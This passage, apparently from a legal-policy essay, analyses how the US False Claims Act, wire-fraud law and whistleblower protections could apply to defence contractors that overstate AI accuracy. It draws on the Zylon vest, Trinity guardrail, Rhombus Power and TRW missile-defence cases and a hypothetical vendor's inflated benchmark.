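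Toyobo paid $66 million in 2018, which brought the government's total recovery to over $132 million. Slightly more than half of that had already come from 16 other parties, including weavers, trading companies and vest makers. Itochu, which imported the fibre for Toyobo, paid $6.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Settles with Itochu Corp. and Itochu International Regarding Defective Bullet-Proof Vests*. The Justice Department alleged that another seller, Lincoln, knew of the defect by December 2001 and kept selling Zylon for armour until the government's report in August 2005.

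These were settlements, and Toyobo's agreement states that it is not a finding of liability. They are still a useful guide to how the government would pursue an AI supply chain. Toyobo made a component and sold it to other companies, much as a model developer sells to an integrator. It also had data about the component's weaknesses that the final buyer lacked. The government pursued Toyobo even though it didn't sell vests to the police officers and the vest makers had failings of their own.

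The suit against Honeywell, which used Zylon in a material for vests, shows how settlements by some companies in a supply chain can reduce what another owes. The government wanted about $35 million in triple damages from Honeywell, but it had already collected about $36 million from other companies over the same vests. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington ruled that those settlements reduced any damages Honeywell owed dollar for dollar. That left essentially only penalties in dispute, and Honeywell settled for $3.35 million. If an integrator had already paid in full for Larkspur's false accuracy figure, the developer could make the same argument.

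### The guardrail: a $663 million judgment reversed

Trinity Industries makes the ET-Plus, a steel device on the end of a highway guardrail that absorbs the energy of a crash so the rail does not spear the car. In 2005 Trinity narrowed the channels that guide the rail into the device, from five inches to four. It crash-tested a version of the new design but left the change out of the documents it gave the Federal Highway Administration, which decides whether federal money can pay for such equipment. Trinity later said the omission was an accident.

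Joshua Harman, who ran competing guardrail businesses, discovered the change and concluded that it made the device dangerous. He took his accusation to the highway agency in early 2012 and sued Trinity as a whistleblower under the False Claims Act. Trinity then confirmed the change to officials. In June 2014, before the verdict, the agency stated in a memo that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since 2005.

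The jury found for Harman anyway in October 2014 and put the government's loss at $175 million. The judge tripled this to $525 million and added a penalty of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false claims, about $138 million in total. After the verdict, many states stopped buying the device. The federal agency ordered eight more crash tests and announced that the ET-Plus had passed them all, although critics disputed one of the results.

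In September 2017 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the judgment and ruled for Trinity. It relied on *Escobar* and held that no reasonable jury could find the omission material to the government's decision to pay, because the highway agency had considered the undisclosed change and Harman's accusations and had kept approving payment. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harman's appeal in January 2019.

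Trinity had the stronger argument on its facts, because the agency knew about the narrower channel as well as the accusation, and said in writing that the device still qualified. The argument would be weaker if the agency had known only about the accusation, because an official who has heard an accusation does not necessarily know that it is true. *Escobar* refers to "actual knowledge" that a requirement was violated, and the First Circuit, in Boston, drew this distinction when the case returned to it in 2016. The Ninth Circuit, in California, noted in a 2017 case about HIV drugs that a regulator may also leave a product on the market for reasons unrelated to whether the seller lied.

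The vest and guardrail cases differ most in how the government responded when it learned the truth. The National Institute of Justice decertified Zylon vests, and manufacturers stopped selling them, whereas the highway agency defended the ET-Plus guardrail. If the Pentagon discovered Larkspur's real score, it would be choosing which kind of record to create, perhaps without realising it.

During a war, a command that has built its planning around one model may have to keep paying for it while it looks for another, and the vendor would later cite those payments as proof that accuracy did not matter. The department could protect itself by telling the vendor in writing that the shortfall is unacceptable, withholding part of the fee, or stopping officers from using the faulty function. It would also help the department to show that the people who approved the invoices had never seen the test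 results, because an analyst's private doubts about a model are not the same as the contracting officer's knowledge.

### Whether AI's opacity is a defence

In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor of the law firm Miller Shah expect AI to make several of these elements harder to prove. They point out that even a model's creators often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and that its behaviour may change after deployment. A contractor could reasonably say that it did not know about a bias or a false output that nobody had designed. Agencies also accept some uncertainty when they buy new technology, so a court might find that they had implicitly consented to inaccurate outputs and that a false claim about the model's abilities was not material.

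The knowledge argument seems weak in the most likely kind of case, because a company can know how often a model makes mistakes without understanding why. Larkspur's engineers could measure 81 per cent without being able to explain a single error. A court has to decide what the company believed about the figure in its bid, and it can establish that from ordinary emails and test logs. Opacity can even hurt the seller, because a company that knows it cannot predict how its model will behave on Persian reports, and promises 98 per cent without testing, has taken the sort of conscious risk that *SuperValu* describes as reckless.

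Opacity is a much better defence to failures that nobody foresaw. If Larkspur really scored 98 per cent before the bid and an update later made it worse in a way the company's tests did not detect, the early invoices were honest and the later ones may have been too. That would change once somebody at the company noticed the decline and the company continued to promise the old standard in its invoices.

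A buyer who accepts some errors can still argue that a higher error rate is material. The Pentagon agreed to 2 wrong answers in every 100 and got 19 in every 100 in Persian. Materiality is easy to argue when the contract states an acceptable error rate. The vendor's position would be much stronger under a prototype agreement that promised only "best efforts", especially if its model documentation had warned that the Persian results were poor.

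Fina and Suzor also suggest that a defendant could blame the person who acted on the model's output. That defence is a serious obstacle in a suit by someone injured in a strike, but it matters much less under the False Claims Act, where the loss is the money the government paid for the product. Larkspur's false accuracy figure would cost the Pentagon the same amount even if officers caught every mistake the model made.

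### What a $40 million contract could cost the seller

The Act sets damages at three times the government's loss but provides no method for measuring that loss when a product partly works. Suppose the experts agree that Larkspur, with its real Persian score, was worth $30 million. On the difference theory, the government lost the price it paid minus $30 million. On the full-price theory, it lost the whole price, because it would not have signed the contract if it had known the truth.

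| | Difference theory | Full-price theory |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $40 million − $30 million = $10 million | $40 million |
| Three times the loss | $30 million | $120 million |
| Penalties for 24 invoices | $343,392 to $686,856 | $343,392 to $686,856 |
| Total | About $30.3 million to $30.7 million | About $120.3 million to $120.7 million |

The Justice Department's 2025 inflation adjustment set the penalties at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. The statute's text still gives the original range of $5,000 to $10,000.

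The choice of theory makes a $90 million difference here, and courts have used both. In the SAIC case, the appeals court in Washington held that the government's loss is normally what it paid minus the value of what it received, but that the government can recover the full price if it proves it received nothing of value. Other appeals courts have awarded the full amount of research and training grants that recipients obtained by lying, because the government received no tangible product whose value could be subtracted.

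If officers had used the model every day for two years, the vendor would have a good case for the difference theory. The full-price theory better fits a failed prototype or a system that cannot serve the one purpose it was bought for. Even under the difference theory, the two sides would dispute the $30 million. The government might argue that an honest bidder offering 81 per cent could have charged nothing, because nobody would have bought such a tool for strike planning.

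Penalties are a tiny part of the total in this example because there are only 24 invoices. They can exceed the damages when a seller's false statements lead to thousands of small claims. In a whistleblower case over the drug company Janssen's marketing, penalties were more than $1.2 billion, compared with $360 million in triple damages, according to Drew, Herbert and colleagues in *Third Circuit Has Opportunity to Rule on Constitutionality of False Claims Act*. A court can also impose penalties when the government has lost nothing.

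A court may reduce the award to as little as double damages if the seller gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation. For Larkspur, double damages would be $20 million or $80 million before penalties. Once it starts sending invoices, a company that has the engineers' memo therefore has a strong financial reason to disclose it promptly.

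None of these sums depends on the harm the model's mistakes cause. If a wrong coordinate killed 50 people, their deaths would add nothing to the total, and their families would receive none of it. But a disclaimer of warranties or a liability cap in the contract would not reduce the total.

### Criminal fraud without a financial loss

A prosecutor could treat the same bid as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In the Supreme Court case *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won two government projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor used another supplier and passed the invoices through the disadvantaged firm. The state was satisfied with the painting, so the contractor argued that nobody had lost money.

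The Court unanimously upheld the convictions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains, the majority held that the fraud is complete once someone uses a material lie to obtain money, even if the victim gets its money's worth. The Court did not decide whether a lie is material whenever a reasonable person would care about it, or only when it goes to the essence of the bargain. Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that the ruling would make a federal criminal of a babysitter who lies about a past conviction, even if she then takes excellent care of the children.

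Larkspur could end up in the same position as the babysitter. Suppose the company invented its test result, but Pentagon testers later found that the model happened to get 98 per cent of Persian reports right. The accuracy claim would be true, but Larkspur would still have lied about testing it. If the contract depended on that test, *Kousisis* would allow a prosecution even though the Pentagon received a model that worked. A civil case might produce penalties but no damages.

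Prosecutors would have to prove an intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt. An invented test result is good evidence of intent, but carelessness about a real one would be a poor basis for a criminal case. A vendor could also contest materiality more easily in the babysitter version, by arguing that the Pentagon cared about the accuracy and not the paperwork. The government could reply that a buyer who can't run hundreds of trials of its own is paying partly for the seller's evidence.

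### Who brings these cases

The best evidence of a false accuracy claim is usually inside the company, and the Act pays insiders to disclose it. A whistleblower sues in the government's name and gives it the evidence. The complaint stays secret, or "under seal", for at least 60 days, and judges often extend this much longer. The government then either takes over the case or leaves the whistleblower to run it. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. Competitors can also sue, as Harman did. However, the Act restricts suits based on information that is already public, and secrecy can end a case over classified software.

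Aaron Westrick, a former law enforcement officer who worked at Second Chance, brought the whistleblower suit over Zylon in 2004. The government joined it in 2005, and Toyobo settled for $66 million in 2018. Westrick received $5,775,000, less than 9 per cent of the settlement, presumably because the payment also settled a suit that the government had brought itself. An AI engineer who brings a similar suit should expect a long wait, and the model in question would be many generations old by the time the case ended.

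Whistleblowers start most cases. Crowell & Moring's *The Top FCA Developments Of 2025* reports that they filed 1,297 of a record 1,698 new suits in the 2025 fiscal year. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.88 billion, the highest ever, but nearly $5.7 billion of that involved health care. Almost a quarter of the total came from a single award against Janssen that is still under appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*. The pace has continued in 2026. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* counted more than $1.8 billion in the first half of the calendar year, and the Justice Department said in April that whistleblowers had already filed over 780 suits in the fiscal year that began in October.

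The government can have a whistleblower's suit dismissed even if the whistleblower objects. Brook Jackson, who had worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, alleged that false trial data had led the government to buy the vaccine. The government at first declined to take part in the suit. It later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with requests for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal over Jackson's objection in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, decided on 13 November 2026.

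The same power would let an administration protect an AI vendor whose product it wants to keep using. The government would have to notify the whistleblower, and the court would have to offer a hearing, but under *Jackson* the government can cite a conflict with federal policy as one reason for dismissal. The Pentagon's strategy of deploying new models within 30 days is one such policy. The dismissal left the government free to bring the claims itself, so a later administration could in theory revive such a case if the time limit had not run out.

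Defendants also argue that whistleblower suits are unconstitutional because they let a private person exercise the president's power to enforce the law. A federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument in 2024 in *Zafirov*, a Medicare case. The judge reasoned that whistleblowers act as officers of the United States, and that under the Constitution only the president, a court or a department head can appoint such officers.

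On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court considered how long a whistleblower's role lasts, how the whistleblower is paid and whether anyone else could take over. The court concluded that the role is temporary and personal, so a whistleblower is not an officer. It sent two other constitutional arguments back to the Florida judge, who had described what whistleblowers do as "core executive power". Every appeals court to rule on the question has upheld the suits.

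The dispute over the whistleblower provisions is probably heading for the Supreme Court, where Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have shown interest in it. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reported in October that the Third Circuit had heard argument in the Janssen appeal in March and then appointed a mediator, so that case may settle without a ruling. Another challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, where two judges have already criticised the provisions. If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still sue AI vendors, but it would have to find the fraud without the whistleblowers who now bring it three quarters of its new cases.

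### The nearest cases to a false AI accuracy claim

Fina and Suzor support their argument with hypothetical AI contracts and name no actual suit over a model's performance. Some such suits may exist without public knowledge, because whistleblower complaints are filed under seal. A former manager at the gene-sequencing company Illumina sued in September 2023 over weak security in its machines, and the government did not announce a settlement until July 2025. A whistleblower suit filed against an AI vendor this year might not become public until 2028.

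The closest settled cases concern tests sellers skipped and scores they inflated. DRI Relays agreed to pay $15.7 million over electrical relays it had sold as military grade without running certain required tests. Its parent company had itself reported the problem to the Pentagon. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations that for more than ten years they had skipped required tests for federally funded roads in Ohio and submitted results copied from earlier reports. An AI vendor that attached an old model's benchmark results to a new model would be doing something very similar.

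The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor, is even closer to Larkspur's. Contractors have to give the Pentagon a score for their own cybersecurity, on a scale from −203 to 110, and MORSECORP had reported 104. Outside consultants then told the company that its real score was −142. It allegedly left the higher score in the government's database for almost a year, and it paid $4.6 million to settle a suit brought by its former head of security. The government's complaint was that the company had a test result that contradicted its reported score and let the buyer keep relying on that score. Its complaint about the 98 per cent in Larkspur's bid would be much the same.

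The Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 over another cybersecurity score. Crowell & Moring report that, according to the government, the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment rather than the systems that held sensitive defence information. An AI vendor could face the same complaint over a benchmark it ran on clean sample documents. The vendor's best defence would be that it described the test honestly, which Georgia Tech allegedly did not do.

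All of these companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the scores or test results were material. The Pentagon's rules prescribe how to calculate cybersecurity scores but not AI accuracy figures, so a judge deciding whether Larkspur's 98 per cent was false would first need to know what the company and the Pentagon had agreed to count as a correct answer.

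## Rhombus Power: disputed claims about predictive AI sold to military commands

Agreeing on what counts as a correct answer is even harder when the product is a forecast. Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells AI software to military commands and says it can predict missile launches, border clashes and invasions. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, published the reporter Kyle Rempfer's investigation of the company, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. The investigation draws on former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments, and concludes that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. These are allegations, and no court has found that the company committed fraud.

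The case concerns predictive intelligence, and there is no public proof that any command has used a general-purpose model from Rhombus to choose targets. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* describes the company's two main products as Guardian, which uses a large language model to help Pentagon staff build budgets, and Ambient, which makes the forecasts. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that Rhombus used generative AI in its best-known forecast, so a similar model may have played some part in the forecasting. However, warning that a country may attack next month is a different task from selecting buildings to strike.

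### Several versions of one forecast

That forecast was of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Anshu Roy, the company's founder and chief executive, has described the forecast in more than one way, and so have journalists.

| Where the claim appears | What Rhombus is said to have forecast |
|---|---|
| Bajak | The invasion, with 80 per cent certainty, four months ahead |
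| The New Republic | When the invasion would begin, with 80 per cent certainty, accurate within a day |
| Roy, quoted by POGO | The attack, "months in advance almost to the day" |
| Roy's letter to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted by POGO | The attack, "accurate within 12 hours" |

All four could be true. Rhombus might have put the chance of an invasion at 80 per cent in October 2021, then worked out the date as troops moved into position. But 80 per cent certainty that Russia would invade at some point is a much weaker claim than the same certainty about a particular day. A buyer who heard only the short version could not tell which claim the company meant.

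To name the day of the invasion four months earlier, as the strongest version of the claim has it, Rhombus would have had to predict the timing of an order that Vladimir Putin may not yet have decided to give. President Biden warned on 18 February that Russia would invade within the week, and The Intercept (2022) notes that this proved accurate. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, and that models which predict exactly where an event will happen often look only a week ahead or less.

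Balakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless cite the "reportedly accurate" Ukraine forecast, along with an American military tool that predicted Taliban attacks, as a sign of the "clear advantages" AI could have in geopolitical forecasting. They rely on Bajak's reporting for the Ukraine forecast and do not confirm it independently. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit focused on technological competition with China, was one of their two publishers. SCSP had some reason to be generous to Rhombus, the lead sponsor of its 2025 AI expo.

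A dated copy of the forecast from the client's files would largely settle the question. Bajak says the client was part of the US government, but Rhombus does not name its government customers.

### How former officials helped with sales

Rhombus could cite ties to about a dozen prominent national security figures. One of them, Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official in the Obama administration, advised the company. She is also managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy she founded with Antony Blinken, and told The Intercept (2018) that the firm helps bridge the divide between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. In 2023, she wrote that Rhombus was helping to warn American authorities about movements of nuclear weapons that had often evaded detection.

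The emails POGO reviewed show former generals and political figures making introductions for Roy. When a deal with Special Operations Command was in jeopardy, Roy asked Flournoy for help getting "fully funded" and suggested she talk to the commander. Military officials warned Rhombus personnel, including Roy, several times to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff in at least one command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover for product failures.

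Critics call this sort of work "shadow lobbying". Rempfer suggests in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that officials find a "strategic adviser" less terrifying, presumably than a registered lobbyist.

The emails may matter more as evidence of who knew what than as evidence of fraud, since making introductions is not fraud and an adviser who sincerely praises a weak product has not lied. A commander who hears the pitch from a former colleague may never see what the command's own staff wrote about the product.

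Rhombus won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in September 2025. The contract seems to have followed a five-year one with the same ceiling, which The New Republic reported was due to expire that month. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, so a court calculating damages would start from the smaller sum the Pentagon had actually paid. Rhombus has also won a multiyear foreign military sale financed by American taxpayers. The False Claims Act can cover money that the US government provides for a federal programme even if someone else spends it, so it might also cover false claims made to a foreign buyer.

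### The allegations and the company's reply

A former Rhombus vice president sued the company in the summer of 2026, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of open-source intelligence products it sold overseas. (Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercial data, such as news reports and satellite images.) The case, *Woodall v. Rhombus Power Inc.*, appears to be a private suit rather than a whistleblower suit in the government's name.

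A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the former vice president's allegations. That finding deserves some weight, since a complaint is only one side's account and no court has tested this one at trial. How much depends on which records the lawyers saw and whom they interviewed. As the spokesperson described it, the finding covers the former vice president's allegations but not what American commands wrote about how well the software worked.

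Rhombus also has at least one success that a customer has vouched for. In 2019 it analysed Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Compared with human analysts working alone, it found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. Brian Drake, the agency's AI director at the time, told Bajak that the work would have been impossible without AI. The project identified existing networks, and such findings are easier to check than forecasts, although "suspicious" is a loose category.

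A military assessment that criticises a product is useful in a fraud case only if it tested what the seller had promised. A command can be dissatisfied with software because it arrives late, is awkward to use or lacks a data feed the government was supposed to supply, but none of these problems would make a claim about forecasting accuracy false. An assessment that compared dated forecasts with later events would be much better evidence.

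Even a damning assessment could help Rhombus if the Pentagon kept paying the company afterwards, just as official knowledge helped the guardrail maker. Rhombus could point to the 2025 contract, but the government could reply that the officials who signed it had not seen the assessments. The emails about going around contracting channels might support this.

### What 25,000 accurate predictions would prove

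According to The New Republic, Roy said in an April 2025 podcast that Ambient made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. Neither the magazine nor the notes for SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Anshu Roy* (2025) specify what counted as a prediction or who judged the accuracy.

Without a definition, the figure could describe a very good system or a useless one. The test is whether the system beats a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly argue that most policymakers would say they didn't need a model to predict that Denmark will be relatively stable in two years and Niger relatively unstable. The table below uses invented questions and base rates to show how many mistakes a simple rule would make in 32,000 predictions. By Roy's figures, Ambient made about 7,000 mistakes.

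| Question | Simple rule | Rule's accuracy | Rule's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a clash on this quiet border tomorrow? | Always say no | 98 per cent | 640 |
| Will shells hit this front-line district tomorrow? | Always say yes | 95 per cent | 1,600 |
| Will this country test a missile this month? | Always say yes | 60 per cent | 12,800 |
| On which of the next 30 days will the test take place? | Pick any day | 3.3 per cent | about 30,900 |

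A system that was right 78 per cent of the time would do worse than the simple rule on the first two questions. On the third it would make 45 per cent fewer mistakes than the rule, and on the fourth its accuracy would be remarkable.

A total can also combine very different accuracy on easy and hard questions. Suppose 30,000 of the predictions were easy and the other 2,000 were hard. If Ambient got 83 per cent of the easy ones right (24,900) and only 5 per cent of the hard ones (100), the total would be 25,000, but the hard ones might be those commanders cared about. Ambient would also reach 25,000 if it got 77 per cent of the easy ones and 95 per cent of the hard ones right.

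The scoring could be unreliable even if the company did it honestly. A prediction such as "tensions will rise" is so vague that a friendly scorer could nearly always find something to support it. Predictions need a date, a place and a definition of success, all written down beforehand. If Rhombus kept such records, Pentagon analysts could check Roy's figure inexpensively by drawing 400 of the 32,000 predictions at random and scoring them without knowing the company's own scores. That sample would estimate the true accuracy to within about four percentage points.

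The 80 per cent in the Ukraine forecast, by contrast, is a probability, and a single event cannot show whether it was right. A buyer would need to see all the events to which Rhombus gave an 80 per cent chance and check whether about four in five happened.

### Fact, opinion, prediction and praise

Roy's claim that Rhombus forecast the invasion almost to the day is legally a statement of fact, even though it concerns a prediction, because documents could show whether the company gave a client that forecast before the war. The 25,000 figure is also a statement of fact, though a judge would first have to establish what Roy meant by "accurate" and whether he believed the number.

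Bajak reported in 2024 that Rhombus Power's system drew on more than 5,000 data streams, but the notes to Powell and Carouso's podcast *Why Should We Care if AI can Predict Future Crises?* give the number as over 500. The two figures may count different things, or one may be a typing error.

A seller does not commit fraud just because its prediction about the future turns out to be wrong. But in a 2012 case about a Lockheed Martin bid for Air Force work, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a deliberately false estimate can create liability under the False Claims Act. A seller would be making such an estimate if it told a command that next year's software would warn of nine out of ten missile launches while its engineers expected it to warn of five.

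Opinions can similarly mislead if the speaker does not hold them or if they imply a basis that does not exist. This applies even to opinions that nobody could prove false, such as Roy's comment to Bajak that predicting adversaries' behaviour would probably be "one of the biggest paradigm shifts" in national security. The Supreme Court explained the rule in *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, with the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Courts have since applied the reasoning to other kinds of fraud. It would be risky for a seller to say "We are confident that this system is ready for combat" if it had never tested the system.

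Rhombus has sold Ambient as a "digital nervous system". That praise is too vague to test, so a court would almost certainly call it puffery.

Half-truths are the hardest category for a company that sells forecasts, because it can advertise its successes and leave out its failures. If a company makes 20 unrelated forecasts, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. "We predicted the coup" would be true, but it would be weak evidence that the next forecast will be right. The seller could fairly reply that no professional buyer expects a brochure to list every mistake. That defence would be much weaker if the buyer had asked about false alarms, or if the seller had presented the successes as a typical sample.

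### When a news report can block a whistleblower

Under the public-disclosure bar, a court must dismiss a whistleblower's suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in a federal hearing to which the government was a party. The rule is meant to stop people from copying an accusation out of a newspaper and claiming a share of the recovery. The Justice Department can still sue, and the government can ask the court to let the whistleblower's case continue.

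In 1994, the federal appeals court in Washington expressed the test as the equation X + Y = Z, where X is the false version of the facts, Y is the true version, and Z is the conclusion that someone committed fraud. The bar applies if the public already has Z, or has both X and Y and can work out Z.

Rhombus's claims about Ukraine had been public for years, but the claims alone did not reveal the alleged facts that would make them false. POGO disclosed at least some of those alleged facts when it reported that the products often fell short. An outsider who filed a suit repeating the investigation would probably lose at once. A suit about a specific false test result missing from the article would have a better chance, though courts disagree about how similar the allegations have to be. The former vice president's complaint would not normally trigger the public disclosure bar by itself, because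 the government is not a party to that case, but news coverage of it could.

The bar does not apply to insiders who are an "original source". Insiders qualify if they voluntarily give the government the information before it becomes public, or if they have independent knowledge that "materially adds" to what is public and give it to the government before filing suit. Suppose a newspaper reports that the fictional Larkspur model "often misreads Persian". An engineer has a memo showing 81 per cent accuracy and can prove that the sales director received it before the company claimed 98 per cent in its bid. The engineer adds the accuracy figure and evidence that the company knew about it. A colleague who had only heard complaints would add very little.

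Someone who suspects fraud is therefore better off going to the government before talking to a reporter. An employee who talks to a reporter first may still qualify, but will have to show that the evidence adds something to the resulting article.

### Protection for employees of defence contractors

Two federal laws protect employees who report this kind of problem. The False Claims Act bars retaliation against people who take lawful steps to stop a violation, and employees who win can get reinstatement and double back pay. They can go straight to court without first filing a whistleblower suit. Bloomberg Law's *Abbott Accused of Firing Manager for Reporting Kickback Schemes* (2026) describes a typical claim, in which a sales manager at a medical device company alleges that it fired him for reporting kickbacks. The court has not yet decided whether that is true.

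A separate statute, which covers more than fraud, protects employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors who report what they reasonably believe to be gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste, a breach of contracting law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The report must go to a recipient on the statute's list, which includes Congress, inspectors general, the officials who manage the contract, and company managers responsible for investigating misconduct, but not journalists or watchdog groups. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and can sue if the department refuses relief or does nothing for 210 days.

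Retaliation claims can fail for lack of a reasonable belief. Bloomberg Law's *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed an executive's claim over Department of Veterans Affairs contracts because the executive had not alleged an objectively reasonable belief that the company was guilty of gross mismanagement. An engineer who merely thinks a forecasting product is mediocre could lose for the same reason, but one who has seen the company report 98 per cent accuracy after measuring 81 per cent would have a much stronger case.

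The Pentagon statute also generally excludes employees of an intelligence agency's contractor when their disclosure concerns that agency's activities. A different law gives them narrower protection. Rhombus has worked for both the Defense Intelligence Agency and military commands, so two of its employees could report the same fault and have different rights, depending on whose contract they worked on.

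Neither law allows an employee to give classified material to someone without clearance. An engineer whose evidence is a classified test log can take it to an inspector general through secure channels, but cannot attach it to a complaint in open court.

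## TRW's missile-defence software: a fraud suit stopped by state secrets

Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the defence contractor TRW, brought a whistleblower fraud suit accusing the company of overstating how well its software could tell a warhead from a decoy. In February 2003 a federal court in Los Angeles dismissed the suit after the government argued that a trial would expose military secrets, so no court decided whether she was right.

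### What the software had to do

A missile attacking the United States could release decoys, such as balloons, alongside its warhead. In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a "kill vehicle", a small craft that would destroy the warhead in space by hitting it, so the vehicle had to tell the warhead from the decoys. Rockwell, part of which Boeing later bought, was designing one version and hired TRW to write the software.

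An infrared sensor measured the heat coming from each object. TRW's software extracted features from those signals, compared them with the features engineers expected a warhead or a decoy to show, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The software therefore depended heavily on advance knowledge of what the enemy's decoys would look like.

Schwartz joined TRW in September 1995 and helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. In February 1996 she told the company that the filter had failed to extract the key features in tests, and demanded that TRW inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April. She said the software failed to distinguish decoys from warheads 90 per cent of the time. TRW denied manipulating its data and cited two outside reviews in its favour.

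### The 1997 flight test

Schwartz later added claims about a June 1997 test. A rocket carried Boeing's sensor above the atmosphere to observe a mock warhead and several decoys, without trying to hit anything. Engineers ran TRW's software only after the flight, on the ground, using signals that Boeing had processed. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published two reviews of the test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) dealt with Schwartz's allegations. A companion review by GAO, with the same main title, dealt with those of Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who accused the contractors and the Pentagon of tampering with the data. The first review lists what the contractors put in writing and when:

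| Date | What the contractors reported |
|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | The software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. |
| 22 August 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent", but it did not cool properly, its power supply made the signals noisy and it raised many false alarms. |
| 11 December 1997 | The sensor detected targets less often than expected, and the software sharply raised the rank of one object near the end. |
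| 1 April 1998 | The software's success rested on about a third of the signals collected. |

The last entry matters most for judging the claim, and it came more than seven months after the first. Pentagon project officials said the contractors had told them about all these problems in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of the conversation.

Boeing defended the word "excellent" by saying that its detectors had produced useful data at temperatures 20 to 30 per cent above the intended level, and that it knew of no other sensor that could do the same. Experts hired by GAO found that the heat had reduced the sensor's detection range by about 7 per cent, and that the noisy power supply caused most of the false alarms. They did not consider the loss of performance extreme, but they had not studied how it affected the software's ability to pick out the warhead.

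The most serious dispute concerned data from the last seconds of the flight. Schwartz alleged that TRW left it out because the software had started to choose a decoy. Boeing said the signals had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen in a real interception. A government review team said instead that the objects were leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that the contractors had also left out several seconds of data recorded before that happened. When TRW analysed a few more seconds in 1998, a decoy rose in the ranking but the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not tell what the remaining data would have shown.

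### Two reviews that did not settle the question

Nichols Research, a company that helped the Pentagon oversee the project, had tested the software on 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirements in 45 of them. But Nichols had given it perfect information about the features of the warhead and decoys, and the simulated attacks were simpler than the flight test. Nichols never ran the software on the flight data, although its engineers said this would take only two weeks once they had everything they needed.

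A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the missile defence office asked for a second opinion from scientists at federally funded research centres. They judged the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work if the expected signals did not closely match the real ones. They checked the flight test using the one-third of the signals that Boeing and TRW had already selected and processed. One team member defended this by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data.

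GAO concluded that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claims about the test. The Justice Department had nevertheless relied mainly on these two reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join the suit. The Pentagon office had also left Boeing to oversee TRW, much as a military buyer today may rely on an integrator to check a developer's model.

Both sides found support in GAO's work. Congressman Howard Berman, who had helped commission one of the reviews, said it verified many of Schwartz's allegations (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, while the Pentagon and the contractors called the study irrelevant because the programme had since moved to another design.

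Berman's reading seems too generous to Schwartz on the flight test. GAO found that the contractors' reports, taken together, had let project officials understand the main results and limits, and a court today would treat that knowledge much as the court did in the guardrail case. The officials did not tell the rest of the Pentagon about the problems, so the parties could still have argued about who knew. Schwartz's original complaint about the filter was a separate matter. According to both reviews, the filter could feasibly provide extra information, but neither established whether it would make the software better at finding warheads, which a trial might have settled.

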